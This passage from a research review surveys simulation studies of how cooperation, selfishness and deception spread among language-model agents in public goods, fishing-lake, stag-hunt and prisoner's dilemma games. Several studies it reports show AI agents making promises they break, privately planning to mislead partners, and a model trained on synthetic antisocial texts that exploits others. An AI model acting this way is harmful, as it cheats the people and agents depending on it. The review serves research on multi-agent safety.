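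Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early simulation of this kind. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, they paired off as donors and recipients, and each recipient received twice what its donor gave up. Donors could see how much their recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, so a stingy agent could receive less later. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, donations rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o, and showed no clear trend among those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models are now old, but the results still show that the same survival rule can push different populations in opposite directions.

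### The copying rule

Two larger studies from 2026 use the Fermi rule, which is gentler than removing the poorer half and was also used in the signalling simulations of Song and colleagues. An agent compares itself with another picked at random and copies the other's type with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other earns. Copying is therefore 50% likely when payoffs are equal, and a larger β makes a difference in payoffs matter more.

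The effect of β depends on the units of payoff. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and set β to 1, so even the largest possible payoff gap makes copying only 73% likely, and a gap of 0.1 makes it 52.5% likely. In a large population, a steady lead of 0.1 would still take a type from 1% to 99% of agents in fewer than 200 generations, and they simulate 2,000.

### Large anonymous groups

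Willis and colleagues simulated the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a Collective attitude, which puts the group's welfare first, and 512 with a Selfish one, for a total of 9,216. The models described each strategy in words and then translated it into code, so the researchers could run games with hundreds of players without querying a model at every move. A user could also read such a strategy before deploying it.

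The simulated population has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, their assistants play four games of 20 rounds in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude under the Fermi rule. Users do not copy the strategy itself, because they would rarely know what program their assistant follows. A user who switches gets a new strategy at random from the matching set. In each generation, a user's attitude and model also each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

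The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the total payoff of all players, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
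| Common-pool resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If payoffs made no difference, random changes would keep the two attitudes at about 50% each. By that standard, selection worked against the Collective attitude even in groups of four, except in the common-pool game. In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude dominated in every game, and the remaining Collective agents were there partly because random changes kept reintroducing them. The 23% score for collective risk is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed. A group with no contributors scores above zero because the lowest total in that game occurs when contributions fall just one short of the threshold, and the contributors get nothing in return.

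Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective agents, and if these groups do very well, other users copy their members. But a Selfish agent is just as likely as a Collective one to be grouped with three Collective partners, so chance alone favours neither attitude. For group selection to favour Collective agents, they must gain more from such partners than a Selfish agent would, which depends on how the partners react.

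Their strategies for the public goods game show how this can happen. Gemini's Collective strategies were closest to a strict rule: cooperate only if all three partners cooperated in the previous round. Four agents that start by cooperating and follow this rule earn 40 points each over 20 rounds. If a constant defector replaces one of them, it earns 2.5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 19, because its partners stop contributing. It exploits them slightly, finishing with 21.5 points to their 20.5, but agents in groups without a defector earn nearly twice as much. The Collective strategies from Claude and GPT were closer to a tolerant rule: cooperate if at least one partner did. Among three tolerant partners, a constant defector earns 2.5 points in every round, for a total of 50, compared with 40 for agents in groups without a defector.

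In a group of 64, neither rule protects cooperation. Suppose 5% of the population always defects. A strict cooperator has an 86% chance of meeting no defectors in a group of four, but only a 4% chance in a group of 64, so cooperation among strict cooperators almost always breaks down. Tolerant cooperators keep contributing, but a single defector among 63 of them earns about 59 points while they earn 39 each.

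The residents face this choice because anonymity prevents them from withdrawing cooperation from the defector alone. The models were also told that their opponents came from other AI systems, with "no shared norms or predetermined coordination". The simulation therefore tests how well considerate instructions fare among strangers, not an established norm that residents can enforce.

The attitudes are also less distinct than their names suggest. When the researchers tested the public goods strategies on every possible history of a short four-player game, Claude's Collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its Selfish ones 8%, but Gemini's cooperated 39% and 14% of the time. In the common-pool game, the word "collective" produced strategies closer to the Selfish set than to those from words such as "altruistic". Raising β to 4 cut the Collective share in common-pool groups of four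 from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94% because Gemini's Selfish strategies had taken over, and these preserved the resource well in small groups. A selfish instruction can therefore spread without harming the group if the model responds with strategies that preserve the resource to increase the player's own payoff.

Making each agent play 16 games per generation instead of 4 barely changed the results. The simulations cover only two group sizes, 4 and 64, so they do not show at what size in between cooperation breaks down. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) describes group size as affecting collective behaviour nonlinearly, so linear interpolation between the two sizes would be unreliable.

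### Matches between two agents

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) obtained much more cooperation from models of the same generation. The study repeats the method that *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) applied to older models. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. Pairs of strategies then played 1,000-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

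For each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, Zúñiga Bolívar simulated a population of four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent, until all 12 had the same attitude. Over 500 runs, cooperative agents took over most often in ten of the 12 combinations. Neutral agents took over most often in the other two, where their strategies cooperated with each other almost all the time. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

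The payoffs explain why. Under the plainest prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.98 points per round against each other, while its aggressive strategies averaged only 1.00 against each other. When a cooperative strategy played an aggressive one, both averaged 1.89. At these rates, cooperative agents would earn more than aggressive ones even if aggressive agents held eight of the 12 places. When Zúñiga Bolívar started the simulation from that mix, aggressive agents took over in only 12% of runs.

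This seems to contradict the results for large groups. The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini. In groups of 64, its Selfish strategies grew to 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. In the balanced prisoner's dilemma simulations, its aggressive strategies took over in no more than 12% of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar does not settle whether the number of agents or the method of selection explains the difference.

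Pairwise reciprocity is a more likely explanation. An agent with only one partner knows who defected and can retaliate without hurting anyone else. Willis and colleagues also note that strategies such as tit-for-tat are harder to apply in games with many players. Their results fit this explanation, since cooperation fell as groups grew even though the population stayed at 512 and the copying rule didn't change. The explanation is still an inference because the two studies differ in other ways, particularly in length. Retaliation has much more time to work in a match of 1,000 rounds than in a game of 20.

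Errors weaken this protection. When Zúñiga Bolívar reversed 10% of moves at random, aggressive agents took over more often in all 12 combinations, doing so in 14% to 40% of runs. An accidental defection can lead two cooperators to retaliate against each other. Aggressive agents lose less from such accidents because they cooperate less.

Entrants also did better when their strategies were refined. When Claude was prompted to criticise and rewrite its strategy, the share of runs that ended aggressive rose from 2% to 23%. However, the rewritten strategies were much more cooperative. They earned 2.43 points per round from each other, compared with 1.00 for the originals, so a takeover by them would reduce the population's payoffs far less.

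Repeated pairwise games also sustained cooperation in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, which simulates 50 GPT-4o agents over 100 generations. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours in a network and passed on its strategy as a written prompt in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation lasted in every language and every type of network, though its stability varied with both.

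### One table or many

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) fixed the number of agents that play together and varied the number whose payoffs matter for copying. In its version of the collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they did not contribute. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group destroys all the remaining money with probability *p*, the risk. The fair share is 2 units per round, which leaves each player with 20 at the end.

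The study tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When copies of one model played together, all except Grok contributed about the fair share at every positive risk, although reaching the target benefits the group only if the risk is above one half. Four of the five kept contributing at zero risk, when a contribution helps nobody, and most of them still did so when the wording was neutral. Adding a sentence to say that only the player's own final cash mattered cut Claude's average contribution at zero risk from about 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, but both returned to the fair share when the risk was only 10%.

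These agents are much closer to norm-following agents than the strategies in the other simulations are. They seem to do what the situation calls for and barely respond to payoffs. They are not all alike, however. Qwen contributed 2 units in each round until the last, when it contributed nothing in 93% of cases. It did this whether or not reaching the target depended on its contribution, so it looks more like a habit than a calculation. How often Qwen withheld its last contribution also varied with the wording of the prompt.

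That habit was enough to make a cooperative group fail. Six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games across three levels of risk. If everyone contributes exactly the fair share, the pool holds 108 units before the last round, and reaching the target takes 2 more from each player. Five Claude agents with one Qwen agent succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude tends to contribute slightly more than the fair share.

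Whether the defaulter's strategy then spreads depends on which players the copying rule compares it with. Within a group, a player that contributes less than the others expects to keep more than they do, whether or not the group meets its target. Suppose the risk is 0.9 and the group misses the target because one player withheld its last 2 units. That player has 22 units left and a 10% chance of keeping them, so it expects 2.2. The other five have 20 each and expect 2.0. If the defaulter had contributed its last 2 units, all six would have kept 20.

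The measured average payoffs at this risk were 9.52 for the Qwen agent and 9.16 for the five Gemini agents, because some tables reached the target. If these six agents are the whole population, the defaulter earns the most. Huynh and colleagues set β to 1 per unit of payoff, so a Gemini agent that compares itself with the Qwen agent has a 59% chance of copying it.

Suppose the same Qwen agent is in a population of 30, with 29 Gemini agents and tables formed at random. A Gemini agent has the Qwen agent at its table only 5 times in 29. Otherwise it keeps 20, so it averages about 18.1, while the Qwen agent still averages 9.52. The chance that a Gemini agent copies the Qwen agent drops to about 1 in 5,500. Even one extra agent, making a population of seven, lifts the Gemini average to about 11.0, because each Gemini agent sits at a table without the Qwen agent one time in six.

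Huynh and colleagues calculated fixation probabilities for every pair of models, then used them to work out the share of time that each model would hold the whole population if newcomers arrived rarely. In a population of 6, Qwen had the largest share at every risk they tested, with 47% at a risk of 0.9. In a population of 30, Gemini held the population almost all the time at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. The winner changed at eight agents when the risk was 0.5 and at seven when it was 0.9. An evaluator who places one defaulter in a single group and ranks agents by earnings could therefore pick the agent that other agents would replace in a larger population.

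The reversal occurs only if members lose a lot when their group fails. Otherwise, the intact groups give fair-share players hardly any advantage. At a risk of 0.1, a defaulter in a failed group expects 19.8 units, almost as much as the 20 that members of intact groups keep, and the other members of the failed group expect 18. Qwen won at this risk in populations of both sizes.

Larger populations do not protect every cooperator either. Grok contributed far more than its share and often kept contributing after the pool had reached the target. At a risk of 0.9, a single GPT agent grouped with five Grok agents had an expected payoff of 30.6 units, compared with 5.8 for the Grok agents. A newcomer of any other model was almost certain to take over a population of Grok agents. Grok resembles the unconditional cooperators that let defectors spread, except that fair-share players could exploit it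 too.

Selection can also remove the margin that protects a table from defaulters. Claude agents pay slightly more than they need to, which lets their tables absorb a defaulter but costs them money when nobody defaults. A Gemini newcomer at a table of Claude agents pays less and still reaches the target, and at a risk of 0.9 it had a 90% chance of taking over a Claude population of 30. The resulting population does better while everyone pays, but a single missed payment can make a table miss the target. The defaulter does not spread through this population, but it can still do considerable damage to the agents it meets.

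These results depend on which models compete and on how strongly payoffs affect copying. Without Qwen, GPT would win in the population of six. With β at 0.1, no model held more than a 34% share of that population. The calculations also reuse payoffs from games played under one prompt, and Qwen might not skip the payment under another.

Selection can also act on whole groups instead of individuals. Huynh and colleagues cite *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, June 2026), in which prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. A firm that judges teams of agents by their joint results would be closer to group selection than a user who looks only at one assistant's earnings.

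### Other routes to selection

A type can also fail because its members are bad for each other. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hunter-gatherer society whose language-model agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children. Some agents cared only about themselves, while others also cared about their kin, about those who cared for them in return, or about everyone. Children inherited their parents' type, so types spread through reproduction rather than by agents copying richer neighbours.

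Across 20 runs in four settings, selection worked strongly against selfish agents. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the value of cooperation, but they also describe a "self-purging effect" among selfish agents, which could rob and fight each other as well as everyone else. Similarly, in the Hawk-Dove game, hawks do worse as they meet more hawks. But selfish AI agents may not always harm each other in this way. For example, two assistants that overuse a shared service slow each other down without disabling each other.

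Selfish agents also had a handicap in the simulation. Newborns started with very little health and usually needed food from a parent, but Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as having children and not caring for them afterwards. Part of the result may therefore come from neglected children rather than failed cooperation. A selfish AI assistant does not have this handicap, because a user who copies its instruction gets a fully working copy at once.

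Users also choose assistants for reasons that the Fermi rule leaves out. Willis and colleagues name brand loyalty, switching costs and any preference other than payoff. They present their results as showing the direction of selection, but not how fast a real population would change. Some of the omitted factors would make payoffs matter less, as lowering β does. When the researchers cut β to a quarter of its usual value, the Collective share in groups of 64 rose to between 23% and 36%, but welfare rose only to between 19% and 26%. Making payoffs matter less therefore weakens selection for selfishness but restores little cooperation. A preference for considerate assistants might do more if it were strong enough to outweigh the loss in payoff, but these simulations don't test whether users have one. A preference for cheap or fast assistants could have the opposite effect.

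*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed that selection on cost can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they solved an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for wrong answers but paid 1 unit for each token of output (roughly a short word or part of one). A new agent replaced any that went bankrupt, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent learned the payment rule or how well it was doing.

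Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second. Successful prompts in the second market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". A model that writes less skips the working that leads to correct answers, so accuracy fell even though nothing in that market penalised it. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single original agent.

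Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied prompts regardless of success. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewording itself may favour more careful instructions. Selection may therefore not explain the entire rise to 94% in the first market. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule out a similar bias, so the trends in their donor game may partly reflect how each model rewrites strategies.

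The agents in this market never interacted, so the experiment does not test cooperation. Still, restraint could disappear in the same way as accuracy. Suppose some assistants use extra tokens to check how heavily others are using a shared service before sending it a request. Users who pick the cheapest assistant would tend to select ones that skip the check, even if no user wanted a selfish assistant.

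## Experiments that place one selfish or deceptive agent in a cooperating group

Most of the copying simulations used a formula to determine which strategies spread, based on recorded earnings from games between them. Language-model agents can complain, make promises and change strategy during a game. To see how much this matters, several research teams have placed one selfish or deceptive agent in a live group of cooperators.

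### A newcomer at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. The team built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource. In its fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good. The five agents can therefore take 10 tons each per month indefinitely. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

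In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way to share the resource. A fifth agent then joined without knowing what the others had agreed. It was instructed to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The resource lasted all 12 months in 33.3% of runs, compared with 53.3% in ordinary groups. The average agent's total catch fell from 66.0 to 34.8, and a score for how equally the agents shared the catch fell from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100.

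Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, five in each of three versions, so survival fell from eight runs to five. The residents' norm was unreliable even without a newcomer, since the resource ran out in seven of those 15 runs. The newcomer also didn't always cause a collapse. In one run it took a large catch in its first month, the residents objected, and it cut back afterward. A profit-seeking agent has some reason to heed such objections, because with nine months left it can catch 90 tons at the sustainable rate but nothing from an empty lake.

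Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that talk could also correct an agent that overfished without being told to be selfish. Five agents running on GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four agents running on DeepSeek-V3, it overfished at first but agreed when the others proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The lake then lasted the full year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, the lake lasted the year in only one run of three, and with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents in the group of five, it collapsed almost at once.

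The residents' abilities also mattered. GPT-4-turbo agents sustained the lake perfectly on their own, but when one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four of them, the lake lasted only 3.7 months on average. Explaining the problem may be enough to correct an agent that overfishes because it planned badly, but a deliberate exploiter already understands the problem.

### An entrant that does not listen

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) tested more determined entrants in GovSim, with one of four agents following a prepared plan. Another model wrote several plans, discarded any that broke the rules, and picked the best by criteria that included persuasiveness and how hard the plan would be to detect. It revised the plan after each month's discussion. The plans covered open greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources early and panic buying.

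Without a defector, groups running on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini always lasted the full 12 months. With one defector, the GPT-4.1-mini groups always collapsed early, after 5.2 months on average. The GPT-5-mini groups lasted the full 12 months in 20% of runs, and 6.0 months on average. Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarize the pattern as collapse within one to seven rounds. Weaker models add little evidence because their groups failed even without a defector. Groups running on Mistral-7B, for example, exhausted the resource in the first month in both conditions.

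The greediest plan was to take 25 units every month and announce it. If the three residents keep taking 10 each, the group uses 55 units a month and the resource runs out in the fourth month. If they instead cut their catch to 6 units each for two months and then take 8, the stock recovers and each resident collects 94 units over the year, about twice the 47.7 that the average agent collected in GPT-4.1-mini groups with a defector. The defector, however, collects 300. GovSim's rules don't let the residents withhold fish from the defector alone, so they can either limit their own catch and sustain the defector's, or let the resource run out for everyone.

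Punishment did the least damage of the six behaviours, because it began only when someone else took too much. In one sample plan, though, the agent takes no more than 8 units a month until somebody exceeds that amount, and takes 40 every month after that. Residents averaged 10 units a month in the groups that never collapsed, so this agent would have punished them for sustainable behaviour.

### One deceiver and one partner

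A collapsed lake shows that an entrant did harm, but not whether its type would spread. To judge that, we also need to know what residents earn when no entrant is present. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports this for a two-player game and compares it with a four-player game. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small model whose weights anyone can download.

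The agents had one of three personas. Deceptive agents put their own payoff above their partner's and could consider misleading their partner. Benevolent agents gave both payoffs equal weight and were averse to deception, but would defend themselves against exploitation. Neutral agents tried to maximize their own payoff. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, without knowing how many rounds there would be. The software flipped 10% of their moves at random, so an agent could not be sure whether its partner's defection was deliberate. In half of the games, each agent could also send its partner one sentence per round.

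The table gives the average payoff per round.

| Payoff to | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Because of the random errors, two agents that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 rather than 3, and two that always tried to defect would average 1.29.

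A rare deceiver among benevolent residents earns 1.63, while the residents earn 1.90 from each other, so by the first stability condition it cannot spread. Among neutral residents, the deceiver exploits its partners, earning 1.69 to their 1.55. But neutral residents earn 2.33 from each other, so the deceiver would die out there too. Deceivers also earn the least against every type of partner in the table, so they would lose ground however common they were. By contrast, constant defectors could displace tit-for-tat players if they started as a large enough share of the population.

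Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not say whether the matrix comes from games with or without messages, but their other results suggest games with messages. In the matrix, only benevolent agents resist both of the other types (they can also displace neutral agents, though by a margin of just 0.01). The researchers recalculated the dynamics 2,000 times from random resamples of their games. With messages, the population moved towards all-benevolent in 70% of the resamples, and deceivers died out. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples and a deceptive population in 26%. So the encouraging figures probably apply only when agents can exchange messages, and deceivers may persist when they can't.

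Messages helped honest agents recover from errors. In one game without messages, two neutral agents each retaliated just as the other returned to cooperation, and they ended in permanent mutual defection. In a game with messages, one agent defected but wrote that it hoped both could cooperate from then on, and they did. Across all games, messages raised the chance that a neutral agent would return to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%. Deceptive agents also made many promises to cooperate, but broke 84% of them. The partner could see the broken promise in the next round and stop cooperating with that agent without harming any other agent.

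Even with messages, the benevolent agents tried to cooperate in only 33% of rounds. A population that seldom cooperates gives a deceiver little to exploit, which may be part of the reason this one resists deceivers so well. Benevolent agents also earn less among themselves than neutral agents do, averaging 1.90 compared with 2.33, so if selection replaced neutral agents with benevolent ones, the whole population would earn less.

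A classifier trained on the text of the deceptive agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling which promises they meant to break. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations made no errors, but the researchers recorded those activations just as the model was about to state its move, so the classifier was detecting a decision the model had already reached. An agent dealing with another company's agent also could not see that agent's activations.

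### One deceiver among three residents

The four-player game is a public goods game set in an orchard. In each round, every agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste. Harvesters split the round's apples equally, and cleaners get nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it level. Once waste passes 15 units, the crop begins to shrink, and at 100 units it fails completely.

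The table shows average apples per round when one newcomer joins three residents of another type.

| Newcomer and residents | Newcomer, with messages | Each resident, with messages | Newcomer, no messages | Each resident, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
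| Benevolent among deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

A deceiver exploits benevolent residents with or without messages, but messages widen its lead over them from 1.62 to 5.75 apples a round. It had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The residents responded by cleaning more often, in 71% to 78% of rounds with messages compared with 62% to 63% without.

Messages had the opposite effect on a neutral newcomer. Without them, it took even more from benevolent residents than the deceiver did, but with them it earned less than the residents. Communication therefore seems to restrain an ordinary profit-seeker but help a liar hide its deception.

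The residents' prompts listed what each agent had done in recent rounds, but the residents had no way to use this information against the deceiver alone, because cleaning makes apples grow for everyone. A benefit is excludable if the group can withhold it from an individual who does not contribute. Tirapongprasert and colleagues argue that deception fails in the two-player game because the benefit of cooperation is excludable there, and succeeds in the orchard because the benefit is not excludable.

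The explanation is plausible, but one game also has two players and private messages, while the other has four players and public ones. A cleaner test would keep the orchard and let residents deny apples to a particular agent. Experiments with punishment come closer to this, but punishment doesn't always protect the group. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), groups had leaders who could punish members, but they still lost more from a single scripted free-rider than its missing contribution.

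The deceiver exploited its three hosts, earning more than they did, but whether deceivers would spread depends on what benevolent agents earn in groups without one. To match the deceiver's 7.13 apples each, four benevolent agents would have to harvest 28.5 apples a round between them, and no group in the table harvested more than 11.5. If groups formed at random and users copied high earners, a rare deceiver would therefore very probably earn more than the typical resident and start to spread. How far it would spread is unclear, because Tirapongprasert and colleagues calculated population dynamics only for the two-player game.

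The deceiver did not reduce the group's total harvest. When agents could send messages, one deceiver and three benevolent agents gathered 11.27 apples a round, compared with 8.67 for one neutral and three benevolent agents. Groups without a deceiver sometimes cleaned so much that they left apples unpicked. The deceiver picked those apples and kept 63% of the harvest. An operator watching total output could notice the selfish entrants in GovSim, because they reduced the catch, but would see an improvement in the orchard.

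### One broken promise in a stag hunt

A single liar is enough to ruin a task that needs everyone to take part. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) studied this in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* with a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. A player who hunts a hare always gets 3, and anyone who hunts the stag while another player hunts a hare gets nothing. Before each of five rounds, every player broadcasts one word.

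Groups of four different models, with no liar among them, hunted the stag together in 77% of rounds and averaged 8.0 points per player. The researchers then replaced one player with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted a hare. Joint success fell to zero, as the rules guarantee, and the remaining players averaged only 1.5 points, half of what they could have earned by hunting hares.

The residents noticed the betrayal but responded differently. In the first round 98% of them hunted the stag, and in the fifth 38% still did. Models that usually switched to hares for good, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 2.42 points, while those that mostly kept hunting the stag, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, averaged 0.45. After four failed hunts, one Qwen agent reasoned that the repeated promises "might indicate a growing trust among the players". Most of these models are older, but a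 newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also inconsistent. It switched to hares for good in all 17 of its trials in groups of four but in only 8 of 14 in groups of six.

This liar sabotages its group instead of maximizing its own payoff. It gets 3 points, more than its victims but far less than the 8.0 that players average in groups without a liar. If residents always hunted the stag and groups of four formed at random, hare hunters would earn more than residents only once they made up over a third of the population. Selection would therefore remove liars of this kind while they were rare. But it wouldn't protect against an attacker who doesn't care what the agent earns, such as someone who has hijacked it to stop a group from working.

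Suspicion can do similar damage even when no agent lies. When El Mir and colleagues told agents that they could see only their neighbours' words, joint success fell to 5%. Joint success was 100% when the researchers hid the same words but didn't tell agents about this or about the number of players.

### Exploiters that nobody instructed

In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed or scripted the entrant to be selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) relied instead on a difference between models, comparing GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The models played the four-player public goods game described earlier, with 100 points per player at stake in each round.

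In single games, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 contributed in only 20. Deliberation seemed to explain part of the difference, because GPT-4o's cooperation fell by about 60% when the researchers made it reason in five or six steps. Other models fit this pattern less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended thinking and in 93 with it, and DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 although it was not a reasoning model.

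Li and Shirado then had mixed groups play ten rounds. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups earned less the more o1 agents they contained. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. Over the rounds, o1 agents contributed somewhat more and GPT-4o agents contributed less. The GPT-4o agents may have been protecting themselves or copying their partners. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

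Residents can also exploit the newcomer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had five agents announce publicly what they would do and then choose in private. They told every agent to maximize its own outcome but did not tell any agent to deceive. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal at the others' expense. When all five agents ran on Llama 4 Maverick, they nearly always ordered the cheap meal and averaged 2.99 points each. When one Llama agent played with four agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 points and the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

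Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpreted announcements. Llama acted as if the other agents' announcements were binding, while Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as if they were not. Letting the Llama agent speak last made its losses worse. The gaps were much smaller in games where a trusting move did not directly give the others money. Agents with a norm of keeping promises can therefore do well among their own kind but still be vulnerable when they join another group.

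A cooperative majority sometimes gets a selfish newcomer to cooperate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen agents contributed nothing when left to themselves, but a single Qwen agent among four Claude agents contributed too, and the group kept cooperation at 99.5% over 20 rounds. The agents saw only anonymous labels, so the Qwen agent must have been responding to what the others did. The majority's example was not enough when a group contained both Qwen and Grok, another defecting model, and had no manager to enforce contributions. In those groups, both models drifted towards contributing nothing.

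One agent in five is also a large minority. In groups so small, everyone can see what the entrant does, and a single agent can use up much of a shared resource. One agent among thousands could do far less damage, but the residents would also be less likely to notice it and have less reason to respond. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would matter more.

### Entrants with a trained disposition

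A model instructed to be selfish may still fall back on cooperative habits, so the instruction is a weak substitute for a selfish disposition. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) instead trained the disposition into Qwen3-32B, using invented articles, reports and forum posts in which people mostly use AI assistants to exploit others. The texts described the users' motives and did not tell the model to be selfish. One of these antisocial agents joined four unmodified ones at the GovSim lake, where every agent's task was to maximize its long-term income.

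The lake lasted the full year in all five runs with unmodified agents. It never did in the 15 runs with an antisocial agent, where it lasted 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others caught 10 tons each. In every run it privately planned to mislead the others, and after making a promise it exceeded its own limit in 82% of the following months. Further training alone does not explain the collapse, because the lake survived in 14 of 15 runs when Kumar and colleagues trained the model on texts about people helping others. It survived in five when they used texts about misaligned AI.

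The antisocial agent exploited its neighbours but still earned less than an agent at a lake without an exploiter. In one run it took 30 tons in the first month, planned to take 12 in each of the next two months and pass off the excess as a mistake, and took 15 in the fourth month, when the lake collapsed. If it kept to its plans, it caught 69 tons in all, whereas taking 10 tons a month for a year would have given it 120. Groups of five antisocial agents lasted only 1.1 months on average, so the type would do even worse once it became common.

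An entrant trained by trial and error to maximize its own catch might be much more dangerous. It could learn to take a large share of the fish every month without letting them run out, as the greedy plan would have done if the residents had cut back. None of the lake experiments trained an agent this way.

Training can also make an entrant persuasive. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained one agent on arguments for defecting and placed it in a population of unmodified Llama 3.1 8B agents. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%, mostly because the resident agents changed their behaviour. The drop was far too large to come from one agent's own defections.

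## Experiments in which norm-followers are misled or converted

The agent trained to argue for defection changed its neighbours' behaviour just by talking to them. Unlike selection, conversion can spread a behaviour that has no payoff advantage. An agent that learns what is appropriate from its peers can change after reading one message, even if the change lowers its payoff, so a whole population can convert in minutes.

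In appropriateness theory, three questions guide an agent, and other agents can influence its answer to each. A false report changes the agent's picture of the situation. An instruction planted by someone other than its principal can change its idea of its own role. Visible rule-breaking changes its idea of what agents like it do, and a minority that never gives up a rival practice can change it too.

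### Planted instructions

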